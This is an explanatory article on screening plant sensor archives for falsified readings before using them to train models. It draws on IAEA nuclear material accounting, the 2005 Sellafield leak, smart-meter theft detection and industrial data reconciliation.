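Countries that have promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes report how much they hold, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to verify the reports. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines the material unaccounted for (MUF) between two stocktakes as

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

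Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the tank's imbalance calculated over months instead of an hour. A positive MUF means that the records show more material than was measured. At a site that only stores intact items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero. At a plant that handles liquids or powders, measurement errors make some MUF normal, so inspectors compare it with its standard deviation, σMUF.

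σMUF depends heavily on how much material passes through the plant. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) describes the usual error model, in which each reading equals the true value multiplied by 1 + r + s. The random error r tends to average out, but the systematic error s, such as a flow meter's calibration error, does not, so its contribution to σMUF grows in proportion to throughput.

Inspectors want to be able to detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a plant that handles 100 times that amount in a year with an error of 0.5%. The table compares it with a larger plant that processes 800 tonnes of spent fuel, about 1% of it plutonium, with an error of 1%, the figure the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing. Both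 tests look only for losses and have a 5% false alarm rate.

| | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium processed in a year | 800 kg | 8,000 kg |
| σMUF | 4 kg | 80 kg |
| Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | 64% | 6% |
| Loss detected 95% of the time | 13 kg | 260 kg |

If the larger plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and counts 560 kg at the end, its MUF is 40 kg. That is five times the 8 kg that concerns inspectors, but only half a standard deviation. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability, the plant would have to reduce σMUF to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

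### Small losses month after month

Closing the balance more often makes a sudden loss easier to detect, because less material passes through the plant between stocktakes, but it does not necessarily help with a gradual loss. Bonner and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if someone spreads a loss over the year in the way that is hardest to detect, a single annual balance is more likely to detect it than twelve monthly ones.

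They also simulated a year of monthly balances at a facility that receives 4 kg of material a month and holds a stock of 40 kg in one version and 4 kg in the other. Random and systematic errors are both 1%. The gradual loss is 0.3 standard deviations of the monthly balance every month, and the sudden loss is 3 standard deviations in the sixth month. The false alarm rate is 5% a year.

| Test | Large stock, gradual | Large stock, sudden | Small stock, gradual | Small stock, sudden |
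|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | 7% | 58% | 7% | 60% |
| Running total of adjusted balances | 71% | 99% | 9% | 63% |
| Best possible test | 82% | 100% | 15% | 98% |

The running total is a form of the CUSUM test. Before adding each balance, it subtracts the part that earlier balances predict. This works well with a large stock because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. A stocktake that reads too high lowers one balance and raises the next by the same amount, so most of the error cancels. With a small stock, most of the error comes from measuring receipts and shipments. Calibration errors in those measurements accumulate every month, just as a steady loss does, and even the best possible test can hardly distinguish the two.

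Bonner and colleagues scaled each loss to the plant's own measurement error, so the gradual loss is about 2.1 kg a year with the large stock and 0.35 kg with the small one. The percentages therefore don't show that a large stock makes a plant safer.

Detection power also depends on how well the inspectors know the measurement errors. Bonner and colleagues repeated the large-stock simulation with uncertain error estimates, for a loss of one standard deviation a month over four months. The power of a simple cumulative MUF could then range from 11% to 92%, while that of the adjusted running total stayed above 96%. A plant that screens its archive rarely knows its meters' errors exactly, so it should prefer tests that stay powerful when the error estimates are wrong.

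### Why inspectors take their own measurements

All these tests assume that the operator's figures are honest. An operator who removes 8 kg and records the loss truthfully must rely on measurement error to hide it. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The operator can instead leave the missing 8 kg in the recorded closing stock. The loss then does not affect MUF, however precise the plant's instruments are. This is a consistent falsification of the account, and the IAEA states that inspectors can detect it only by measuring the containers themselves.

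Inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose containers at random. If they measure n of the N containers in a group, the D statistic estimates the total discrepancy as

D = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value).

Suppose a store has 200 containers, each with a declared content of 2 kg of plutonium, and 8 kg is missing. If somebody took 40 g from every container, any sample will include falsified containers, but the measurements have to be precise. If the differences between the operator's and inspector's measurements vary randomly by 1% of the content, with a further 0.5% uncertainty from calibration, measuring 20 containers gives a D of about 8 kg with a standard deviation of 2.2 kg, and a 98% chance of detection.

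If the missing 8 kg came from emptying four containers, even a crude instrument would recognise an empty one, but the inspectors have to pick it. A sample of 20 has only a 35% chance of including any of the four. The IAEA's formula for the sample size is

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)),

where d is the number of falsified containers and β is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For a 5% chance of missing them, inspectors would need to check 106 of the 200. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers and sensitive ones on a random sample. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95%.

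*Notes on the MUF-D statistic* points out that falsified data make D more variable. In the example with four empty containers, a sample of 20 gives a D close to zero 65% of the time and about 20 kg or more otherwise, but almost never the true figure of 8 kg. A test that assumes D is normally distributed can therefore be misleading, and inspectors also test each container's difference separately.

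An operator could also hide part of a loss with false records and leave the rest in MUF. To counter this, the IAEA calculates MUF − D, the balance based on the inspectors' values. Each difference enters D with the sign its quantity has in the MUF equation. If 8 kg is missing and the operator overstates the closing stock by 4 kg, MUF is 4 kg, D is −4 kg and MUF − D is 8 kg.

Using the inspectors' values removes the effect of false records but adds the inspectors' own measurement errors. Operators often analyse samples in a laboratory, while inspectors often bring portable radiation detectors to the plant, where conditions are harder to control. Bonner and colleagues therefore describe another approach, in which inspectors first test the operator-inspector differences and rely on the operator's balance if none is significant.

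Neither approach covers quantities that the inspectors never measure, because the IAEA has to use the operator's figures for them. The IAEA warns in its glossary about "MUF tuners", entries such as waste, discards or corrections that an operator can use to bring MUF to any value. In a process plant, unverified figures for flaring, evaporation and manual meter corrections can likewise make a false balance close.

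### The 2005 leak at Sellafield

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England dissolved spent nuclear fuel to recover its uranium and plutonium. In 2004 a pipe began to leak where it entered the tank that weighed the dissolved fuel. By the time the operator found the leak on 20 April 2005, about 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 times the amount of plutonium inspectors aim to detect.

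This was an accident, and nobody had falsified the accounts. The liquid stayed inside the cell, no one was injured, and the operator recovered all of it. But the case shows what a material account looks like when a large quantity is actually missing.

| Date | Evidence of the leak |
|---|---|
| July–August 2004 | Small discrepancy in the accounts |
| August 2004 | Sample from the cell contains 50 g of uranium per litre |
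| January 2005 | Pipe breaks completely and the leak speeds up |
| March 2005 | Large discrepancy in the accounts |
| 20 April 2005 | Camera inspection finds the liquid |

The discrepancy was in the shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what a sender declares and what the receiver measures. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported an early difference of 0.59%, outside the normal limits of ±0.45%, and a difference of 3% in March 2005. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) notes that the first of these caused no concern. Bellona, an environmental organisation, quotes the British safety regulator's finding that staff lacked "a questioning attitude" even when the accounts indicated a problem.

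The account was also slow because, as Livens and Bodel explain, its figures depended on laboratory samples and complex calculations that could take more than a month after a processing campaign ended. Its purpose was to verify that nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, not to monitor the plant. A level gauge in the cell was meant to detect leaks, but its float had stuck. Even after the leak was discovered, the gauge did not show a high level until somebody tapped the tube.

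The stuck gauge matters more than the delay for screening training data. A model trained on data from those eight months would have learned from a false level reading that looked normal, and only a comparison with separate records would have exposed it. The account revealed the problem because it compared the tank's measurements with figures declared for the fuel before it reached the tank.

The discrepancy could not show where the material had gone, and it took a camera in the cell to settle the question.

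### Feeder meters and neighbours

Electricity companies can make a similar comparison on a feeder, a line that supplies a group of customers. The meter reading at the start of the line should equal the sum of the customers' readings plus the losses in the wires and transformers. The companies calculate those losses from the equipment's specifications.

Badrinath Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *F-DETA*, studied how customers could cheat this check by falsifying smart meter data. They cite a 2010 FBI report of altered smart meters in Puerto Rico costing the utility an estimated $400 million a year. The table shows a simple case with three customers, in kilowatts.

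| | Feeder meter | Thief | Neighbour A | Neighbour B | Losses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Thief's reading lowered | 10.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Neighbour A's reading raised too | 10.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Badrinath Krishna and colleagues prove that when the feeder meter is correct, a thief who lowers their own reading can pass the check only by raising at least one neighbour's, because the customers' readings must still add up to the feeder total. The neighbour then pays for the thief's electricity, so a trusted feeder meter protects the utility's total revenue but not any individual customer's record.

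The check is still useful because it detects thefts that leave no trace in the customer's own data. If a thief taps the line just before the meter, the meter can keep recording a typical household's use, but the feeder balance would show a gap between the energy supplied and the energy metered.

On a large feeder, as in a large reprocessing plant, a small percentage error can hide a theft. If 500 customers use 1 kW each and the utility's estimate of losses is wrong by 1% of the total, the 5 kW gap is larger than the theft in the table. Extra meters further down the network divide the balance into smaller ones and narrow the search for a thief, who would then have to falsify those meters too. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues trust only the meter at the substation, which can have a direct, separate connection to the utility's control centre.

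They looked for changes in each customer's pattern of use to find falsifications that pass the balance check. They took 74 weeks of half-hourly readings from 500 customers in Ireland, used 60 weeks for training, and added simulated theft to the rest. One detector checks whether each reading falls within the range that a forecasting model expects. Another also checks the average and variance of a set of readings. Their new detector sorts a week's readings into ten ranges and measures how far the distribution differs from the customer's usual one. The table gives the share of customers for whom each detector worked.

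| Falsification | Forecast range | Forecast range, average and variance | Weekly distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's readings raised | 0% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Thief's readings lowered | 0% | 10.8% | 72.6% |
| Thief's use moved to cheaper hours | 0% | 0% | 72.8% |

The comparison favours the new detector, because the researchers designed the raised and lowered readings to evade the other two. They did not test it against a thief who knows about the weekly distribution and tries to preserve it. Moving reported use to cheaper hours preserves the distribution, and they detected this kind of theft only by analysing peak and off-peak readings separately. However, their scoring was strict, because a detector failed for a customer if it missed the theft or flagged a normal week.

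False alarms would still be a burden in practice. Five percent of the training weeks exceed the detector's limit, so it would flag about 25 of the 500 customers in an ordinary week.

The experiment also accidentally poisoned its forecasting model. The model kept learning from the readings it received, so its expected range followed the false values instead of the customer's real use.

### What carries over to a plant historian

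Nuclear inspectors have more access and authority than most people who check a plant historian. In June 2025, for example, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) interviewed staff at Sellafield and carried out sample checks. ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 53239* (2025) rates the site's material balance, accounting records and operating records green. An ordinary refinery or paper mill usually has no outside body that compares its archived sensor readings with independent measurements.

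Inspectors can also remeasure a container of plutonium months later, but a plant can't remeasure a past flow through a pipe. A plant that wants a D statistic for its flows therefore has to collect the second set of readings at the same time as the first. Engineers could attach a portable flow meter to a pipe at random hours and keep its readings outside the historian, which would expose falsification at the sensor as well as in the archive. Saving a second copy of the installed sensor's signal would be cheaper, but it would expose only changes made after the signal was copied.

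If someone falsified 88 of the 8,760 hours of data in a year (1%), the IAEA's sampling formula gives 294 random hourly checks for a 95% chance of hitting at least one false hour. If only nine hours were false, engineers would need 2,481 checks. The checks must be precise enough to recognise the false values, and the falsifier must not know in advance which hours will be checked. For an existing archive, the plant can check only against the independent records it happens to have kept.

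Some of the IAEA's methods work without an inspector. An operator could hide a loss by exaggerating the plant's measurement errors, which would raise σMUF and make the discrepancy look normal. The IAEA therefore compares σMUF with published standards for each type of plant. Engineers could set the limits of a balance screen from calibration certificates and manufacturers' specifications, rather than only from the scatter in an archive that may contain false readings.

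Choosing what size of falsification to look for is harder for a process plant than for the IAEA. The IAEA can work backwards from 8 kg of plutonium to the precision and number of samples it needs. There is no equivalent figure for a soft sensor or an anomaly detector, so the plant would have to estimate a limit for each model, for instance by adding simulated errors to the model's training data.

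The electricity case applies to process plants with less adjustment. The ten oil wells that share one sales meter are like customers on a feeder, and moving production from one well's record to another's is like a thief shifting consumption onto a neighbour's meter. The neighbour receives a bill and may complain, but no one is billed for an archived flow reading that is too high, so a false record can remain unchallenged until an engineer compares it with something else.

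Electricity theft is also easier to anticipate because a thief has to lower the reported cost of the electricity, which limits the useful falsifications. Bhattacharjee, Thakur and colleagues (2017) consider organised rivals who compromise smart meters for other reasons and may raise readings as well as lower them. Someone who wants to mislead a model may likewise gain as much from a reading that is too high as from one that is too low.

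Theft and leaks leave physical evidence, such as an emptied container, a tapped line or liquid on the floor, but editing an archive leaves none in the plant. If a historical balance fails and engineers find no leak, unmetered pipe or faulty instrument, they should compare the stored values with backups and the historian's log of changes.

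## Running the check on operating plants' records

Most failed balances in a working plant come from the way the historian stores data, changes in operation or ordinary faults, rather than from falsification. Comparing a suspect segment with backups and change logs also takes an engineer's time. To run the screen, engineers recover the original readings, line up the clocks, allow for periods when the plant was changing, estimate the meters' noise and run the tests. They then keep, exclude or investigate each flagged segment. Every step can raise false alarms or hide a false reading.

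### Recovering the original readings

Many data historians discard most of the readings that instruments send. AVEVA documents a common method called swinging door compression, which stores one reading, then skips later ones for as long as a straight line can follow them to within a set tolerance. When someone requests the data, the historian returns values from straight lines drawn between the stored points. Control Global notes that plants may still accept a tolerance of 1% out of habit from when disk space was expensive. On a flow meter with a range of 100 tonnes an hour, that is 1 tonne an hour, twice the noise assumed for the tank's flow meters.

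Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, applied this compression method to three flow records from BP plants. Compression changed each record's average and reduced its variance, and they warn that engineers could mistake the shift in the average for a leak. They advise against analysing data if the historian has kept fewer than one reading in three. In an archive from Celanese Canada, only five of 21 tags met that standard, and for the worst tag the historian had kept about one reading in 94.

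Compression also distorts the noise estimates that the tests need. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025) reports that compression understated the standard deviation by 8% and that aggressive settings hid 35% of brief anomalies. If engineers estimated noise from compressed data and got a figure 8% too low, a test meant to flag 1% of clean segments would flag 1.8% of the clean segments recorded without compression.

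The discarded readings are lost unless the plant kept another copy, but engineers can find out which tags the historian compressed. Values interpolated along a straight line are each exactly halfway between their neighbours, and Thornhill and colleagues count such values to estimate how many readings are missing. The data must have the original time interval, or the method underestimates that number. For example, if the historian kept 5 of 120 ten-second readings, it kept one in 24. Someone who exports the same data at one-minute intervals gets 20 values and would conclude that the historian kept one in four.

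Gaps in the record can also cause a large loss of data. In five years of data from a crude oil preheat train, Acerbi found that 6.3% of the entries were missing and deleted every set of readings with a gap. If the gaps had fallen at random among the 24 instruments, only 21% of the sets would have been complete. Gaps usually coincide, so the real loss was probably smaller. A screen can avoid much of this loss by dropping only the balances that use the missing reading.

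Clock errors matter most when flows are changing. Suppose the flow through a tank rises from 50 to 60 tonnes an hour over ten minutes, and the outflow meter's clock is two minutes wrong. The one-minute balances are out by 2 tonnes an hour during the rise, but the hourly balance is out by only 0.33, which is within the noise. If the clock missed the change to summer time, the balance would be out by 10 tonnes an hour for an hour. Engineers could estimate a clock error by shifting one record until the balance closes, but that might also bring a falsified record into agreement, so it is safer to align the records on a shutdown that every instrument recorded.

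### Steady periods and stored material

Steady-state balances fail when material builds up in a unit, so engineers often select steady periods before testing. *Steady-State Identification, Gross Error Detection, and Data Reconciliation for Industrial Process Units* describes doing this for a crude oil distillation unit. Successive readings were strongly correlated, so the researchers added random noise. In a screen for falsified data, the added noise would hide small changes, so readings taken further apart would be better.

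Selecting steady periods can also favour false data, because a level reading that somebody has frozen at a normal value looks steadier than any genuine one.

The alternative is to include storage in the balance. Greg Stanley and Associates note that changes in tank level are easy to add to a steady-state flow network. Boilers are harder, because they hold a changing mixture of water and steam. In *Multivariate Sensor Data Analysis for Oil Refineries* (2018), Khodabakhsh, Ari and colleagues compared three ways of checking the boilers at a Turkish refinery run by Tüpraş. The first required water in to equal steam out at every moment. The second used a Kalman filter, which allows for delay but doesn't enforce the mass balance. The third, their own, added a constraint to the filter so that inflow and outflow can differ briefly but must agree in the long run.

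| Method | Readings flagged in real boiler data | Simulated periods of extra sensor noise found |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at every moment | 522 | Not compared here |
| Kalman filter | 215 | 78% |
| Kalman filter with long-run balance | 241 | 91% |

The Kalman filter flagged readings only at sudden jumps in flow. Khodabakhsh and colleagues think the static balance's extra flags were false alarms. That is plausible, since the static balance also raised more false alarms in their simulations, but the refinery had no record of which real readings were wrong. The dynamic methods, however, can learn to treat a sensor's extra noise as normal.

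### Choosing a period to trust

Engineers usually set the tests' limits from past data, as Khodabakhsh and colleagues did for the boilers. The covariances they published imply that the imbalance has a standard deviation of about 3.5 tonnes an hour, so a 5% test flags only imbalances above 6.8 tonnes an hour, which is 10% to 15% of the usual flow of 45 to 70. Part of this scatter probably comes from changes in operation rather than the meters, and a limit this wide would let many false readings through.

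A falsified reference period does more damage. Suppose someone lowered the tank's outflow reading by 5 tonnes an hour in half of the hours that engineers use to set the limits. The imbalance then appears to have an average of 2.5 instead of zero and a standard deviation of 2.6 instead of 0.7. False and genuine hours are equally far from that average, so both pass. If the outflow reading was 5 too low throughout the reference period, the screen would accept the false hours and flag the genuine ones that followed.

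Zong and colleagues argue that correcting a measurement requires evidence from outside its own channel, and the same applies to choosing a reference period. A month in which sales meters, stock counts and laboratory results all agree with the archive is a better choice than one that merely looks normal. Special tests can also provide outside evidence. *Tracer Measurements Compared to Process Data Reconciliation in Accordance with VDI 2048* (Hungerbuhler and Langenstein, 2007) compares reconciled flows in nuclear plants with tracer measurements. A tracer test adds a known amount of a substance to the water and measures its dilution, so it doesn't depend on the installed flow meter.

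Even a well-supported reference period goes out of date, because meters wear and a new bypass pipe can make the old balance wrong. Engineers therefore need several periods, each with its own evidence, and should find out why any two disagree before setting limits.

### What the tests find in working plants

Sjulstad and colleagues describe three episodes on the Norwegian oil field where each well has three flow estimates. In one, in spring 2021, the physics-based simulation of a well kept giving zero flow while the well was producing. The test flagged the simulation, but it also flagged the other two estimates, because the false zeros had shifted the reconciled flow away from their values. Identifying the simulation as the faulty estimate required additional rules.

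In November 2022, all three estimates for another well failed the check together. On one day the test statistics were 8.7 for the simulation, 5.1 for the machine-learning model and 4.1 for the physical meter. The simulation, which had the highest statistic, was the faulty estimate because it didn't cover the well's operating conditions at the time, but the engineers established this only in hindsight.

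In January 2023, the first well entered conditions that were rare in its machine-learning model's training data, and the model's estimate failed the test. The system flagged the estimate a day late because it used strict limits, with false alarm rates of 1% to 0.01% depending on the type of measurement. It left the estimate in the calculation because the developers and the field's engineers had agreed to be cautious about automatic removal.

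Acerbi's preheat train had much less redundancy, and the mass balances could check only three of its seven flow meters. The number of flagged readings ranged from 12 to 59, depending on the robust estimator and the cut-off. One temperature sensor's low readings came in blocks, which Acerbi thinks the data historian probably recorded during cleaning. Another sensor had up to 17 flags, most of them probably false alarms. A third had suspiciously low readings that the test missed because the reconciled values fell too.

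A plant can have a high share of redundant meters and still lack strong protection against falsified readings. In the crude oil unit at the Turkish refinery, all 17 flow sensors appear in a balance, but there are only three balances. That leaves 14 independent ways to change the readings while still satisfying every balance.

Nuclear power stations often use reconciliation to correct the measured flow of feedwater, the water that the reactor's heat turns into steam. Operators calculate the reactor's thermal power from this flow, so a 1% error in the measured flow causes an error of about 1% in the calculated power. Mathebula (2016), in *Application of Process Data Reconciliation in Power Plants*, attributes at least 80% of the uncertainty in thermal power to feedwater flow, and lists fouling, erosion and debris among the causes of meter error. Hungerbuhler and Langenstein put the best achievable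 accuracy of the usual meters at 1%.

According to *Improved Thermal Performance Through Data Validation and Reconciliation*, from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), most of these plants should already have the necessary sensors. Jansky reports that more than 42 nuclear units use an online reconciliation system, which helps to correct feedwater flow and temperature measurements. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade publication, says that reconciliation also reveals leaks past valves that should isolate parts of the steam cycle.

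Fouling shifts a flow reading slowly, and a patient falsifier might do the same. If a plant applies a correction factor without inspecting the meter, the factor will compensate for falsification as readily as for fouling. The thermal power calculation would then be right, but the archive would still contain the false flow, and nobody would have a reason to look for its cause.

These cases give counts of flagged readings. Figures for the share of a year in which a plant's balances close are hard to find, and they would depend heavily on the limits each plant chose. Where engineers found an explanation for a flagged reading, it was a failed model, a fouled meter, a leak or a change in operation.

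### Twenty falsified hours in a year

Falsified segments are likely to be rare, so even with a good test, most flags will fall on genuine data. Suppose someone has falsified 20 of the 8,760 hourly segments in a year of records. If the test flags 1% of genuine hours and 50% of falsified ones, it produces about 87 false flags and 10 true ones, so only about one flag in ten marks a falsified hour.

A stricter limit improves that ratio but misses more falsified hours. The table assumes normally distributed noise and falsifications of constant size.

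| False alarm rate | Clean hours flagged | Falsified hours flagged, of 20 | Falsified share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 437 | 15 | 3% |
| 1% | 87 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 5 | 35% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 68% |

Genuine meter faults greatly reduce the share of flags that fall on falsified hours, and a stricter limit barely helps. Suppose a meter also went wrong for two weeks, with an error as large as that in the falsified readings. At the 1% false alarm rate, the screen would flag about 168 of those 336 hours, and falsified hours would make up 4% of all flags. At 0.01% they would make up 5%, because the stricter limit reduces detection of the fault and the falsification equally.

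Grouping neighbouring flags reduces the work, because the 168 flags from the faulty meter then need only one investigation. It can also make the screen more powerful. If the noise is independent from hour to hour, a year of clean data contains only about one pair of consecutive flags at the 1% rate. A falsification lasting 20 consecutive hours produces at least one pair 98% of the time. But falsifying 20 hours scattered across the year would usually not produce a pair, and noise that persists from one hour to the next would create more false pairs.

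### Looking for an honest cause

Since a test result can't show intent, engineers have to look for other records that support an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Possible honest cause | Where to look for support |
|---|---|---|
| One reading drifts for months | Fouled or worn meter | Calibration and inspection reports |
| Material disappears at one unit | Leak or unmetered stream | Site inspection, valve positions |
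| Balance fails from a certain date | Change to the pipework | Engineering change records |
| Brief imbalance when a flow jumps | Material stored in the unit | Level and pressure readings |
| Block of unusual temperatures | Cleaning | Maintenance log |

The explanation also has to fit the size and direction of the imbalance. A tank leak can make the measured outflow too low, but never too high. Cleaning one heat exchanger can explain odd temperatures there, but not a false flow reading at the other end of the plant.

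If engineers confirm an honest cause, they can often keep the segment and drop or correct the faulty tag. If they find evidence of falsification, they should exclude the segment and examine everything else that the same person could have changed. If a flag remains unexplained, they can hold the segment back from training until somebody has checked the historian's change log. They should write down the reason for each decision. The language model that Nesland and colleagues used as a filter outputs a one-sentence reason for every record, which makes its choices easier to review before the next retraining.

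Deleting only the flagged reading keeps the rest of the segment but uses up redundancy. Kongchuay and Siemanond (2014), in *Data Reconciliation with Gross Error Detection using NLP*, simulated a heat exchanger with two more measurements than it needed. When one reading was false, deleting it cut the global statistic from 16.9 to 0.2. When two were false, deleting the first left the statistic at 4.5, above the limit of 2.7. They could not delete the second and reconcile again, because no spare measurement would have remained to check the others.

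### What exclusion costs the model

A steady-state balance is most likely to fail during start-ups, upsets and product changes, which are already scarce in plant records. Thebelt and colleagues note that better control systems reduce the variation in these records further.

Suppose a plant spends 2% of the year, or 175 hours, in such transitions, and the screen flags 60% of those hours and 1% of the rest. Excluding the flagged hours would remove only 2.2% of the archive but 60% of the transition hours.

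The harm from losing these records depends on what the model has to learn. Suppose the plant's throughput has the same average in steady operation and during transitions, but a standard deviation of 2 tonnes an hour in the former and 10 in the latter. The uncertainty in a simple linear model's fitted slope grows by only about 12%. But a controller that learns start-ups from past logs loses more than half of its examples, and an anomaly detector trained on the remaining records may raise an alarm at every ordinary start-up.

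In January 2023, the oil well's machine-learning model failed the test because the well had entered conditions that the training data did not cover. Sjulstad and colleagues say that such models need retraining on data from the new conditions. If the plant had excluded the whole day because of the flag, it would have removed data needed for that retraining.

Balances with storage terms can test data from a transition, so engineers don't have to reject the data untested. Engineers could also give doubtful segments less weight in training. Nesland and colleagues considered this but chose to keep or exclude each record, because the right weight is hard to determine and can depend on the model. A simpler check is to train the model with and without the doubtful segments. Whether to keep them matters little if the predictions hardly change, but if the predictions change a lot, engineers should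 investigate those segments first.

Automatic exclusion also creates a weakness. If an archive contains only three start-ups, someone could falsify one flow reading in each so that the balances fail, and the screen would remove all three from the training data. An engineer should therefore review every flag on a rare operating state before anyone deletes the segment.
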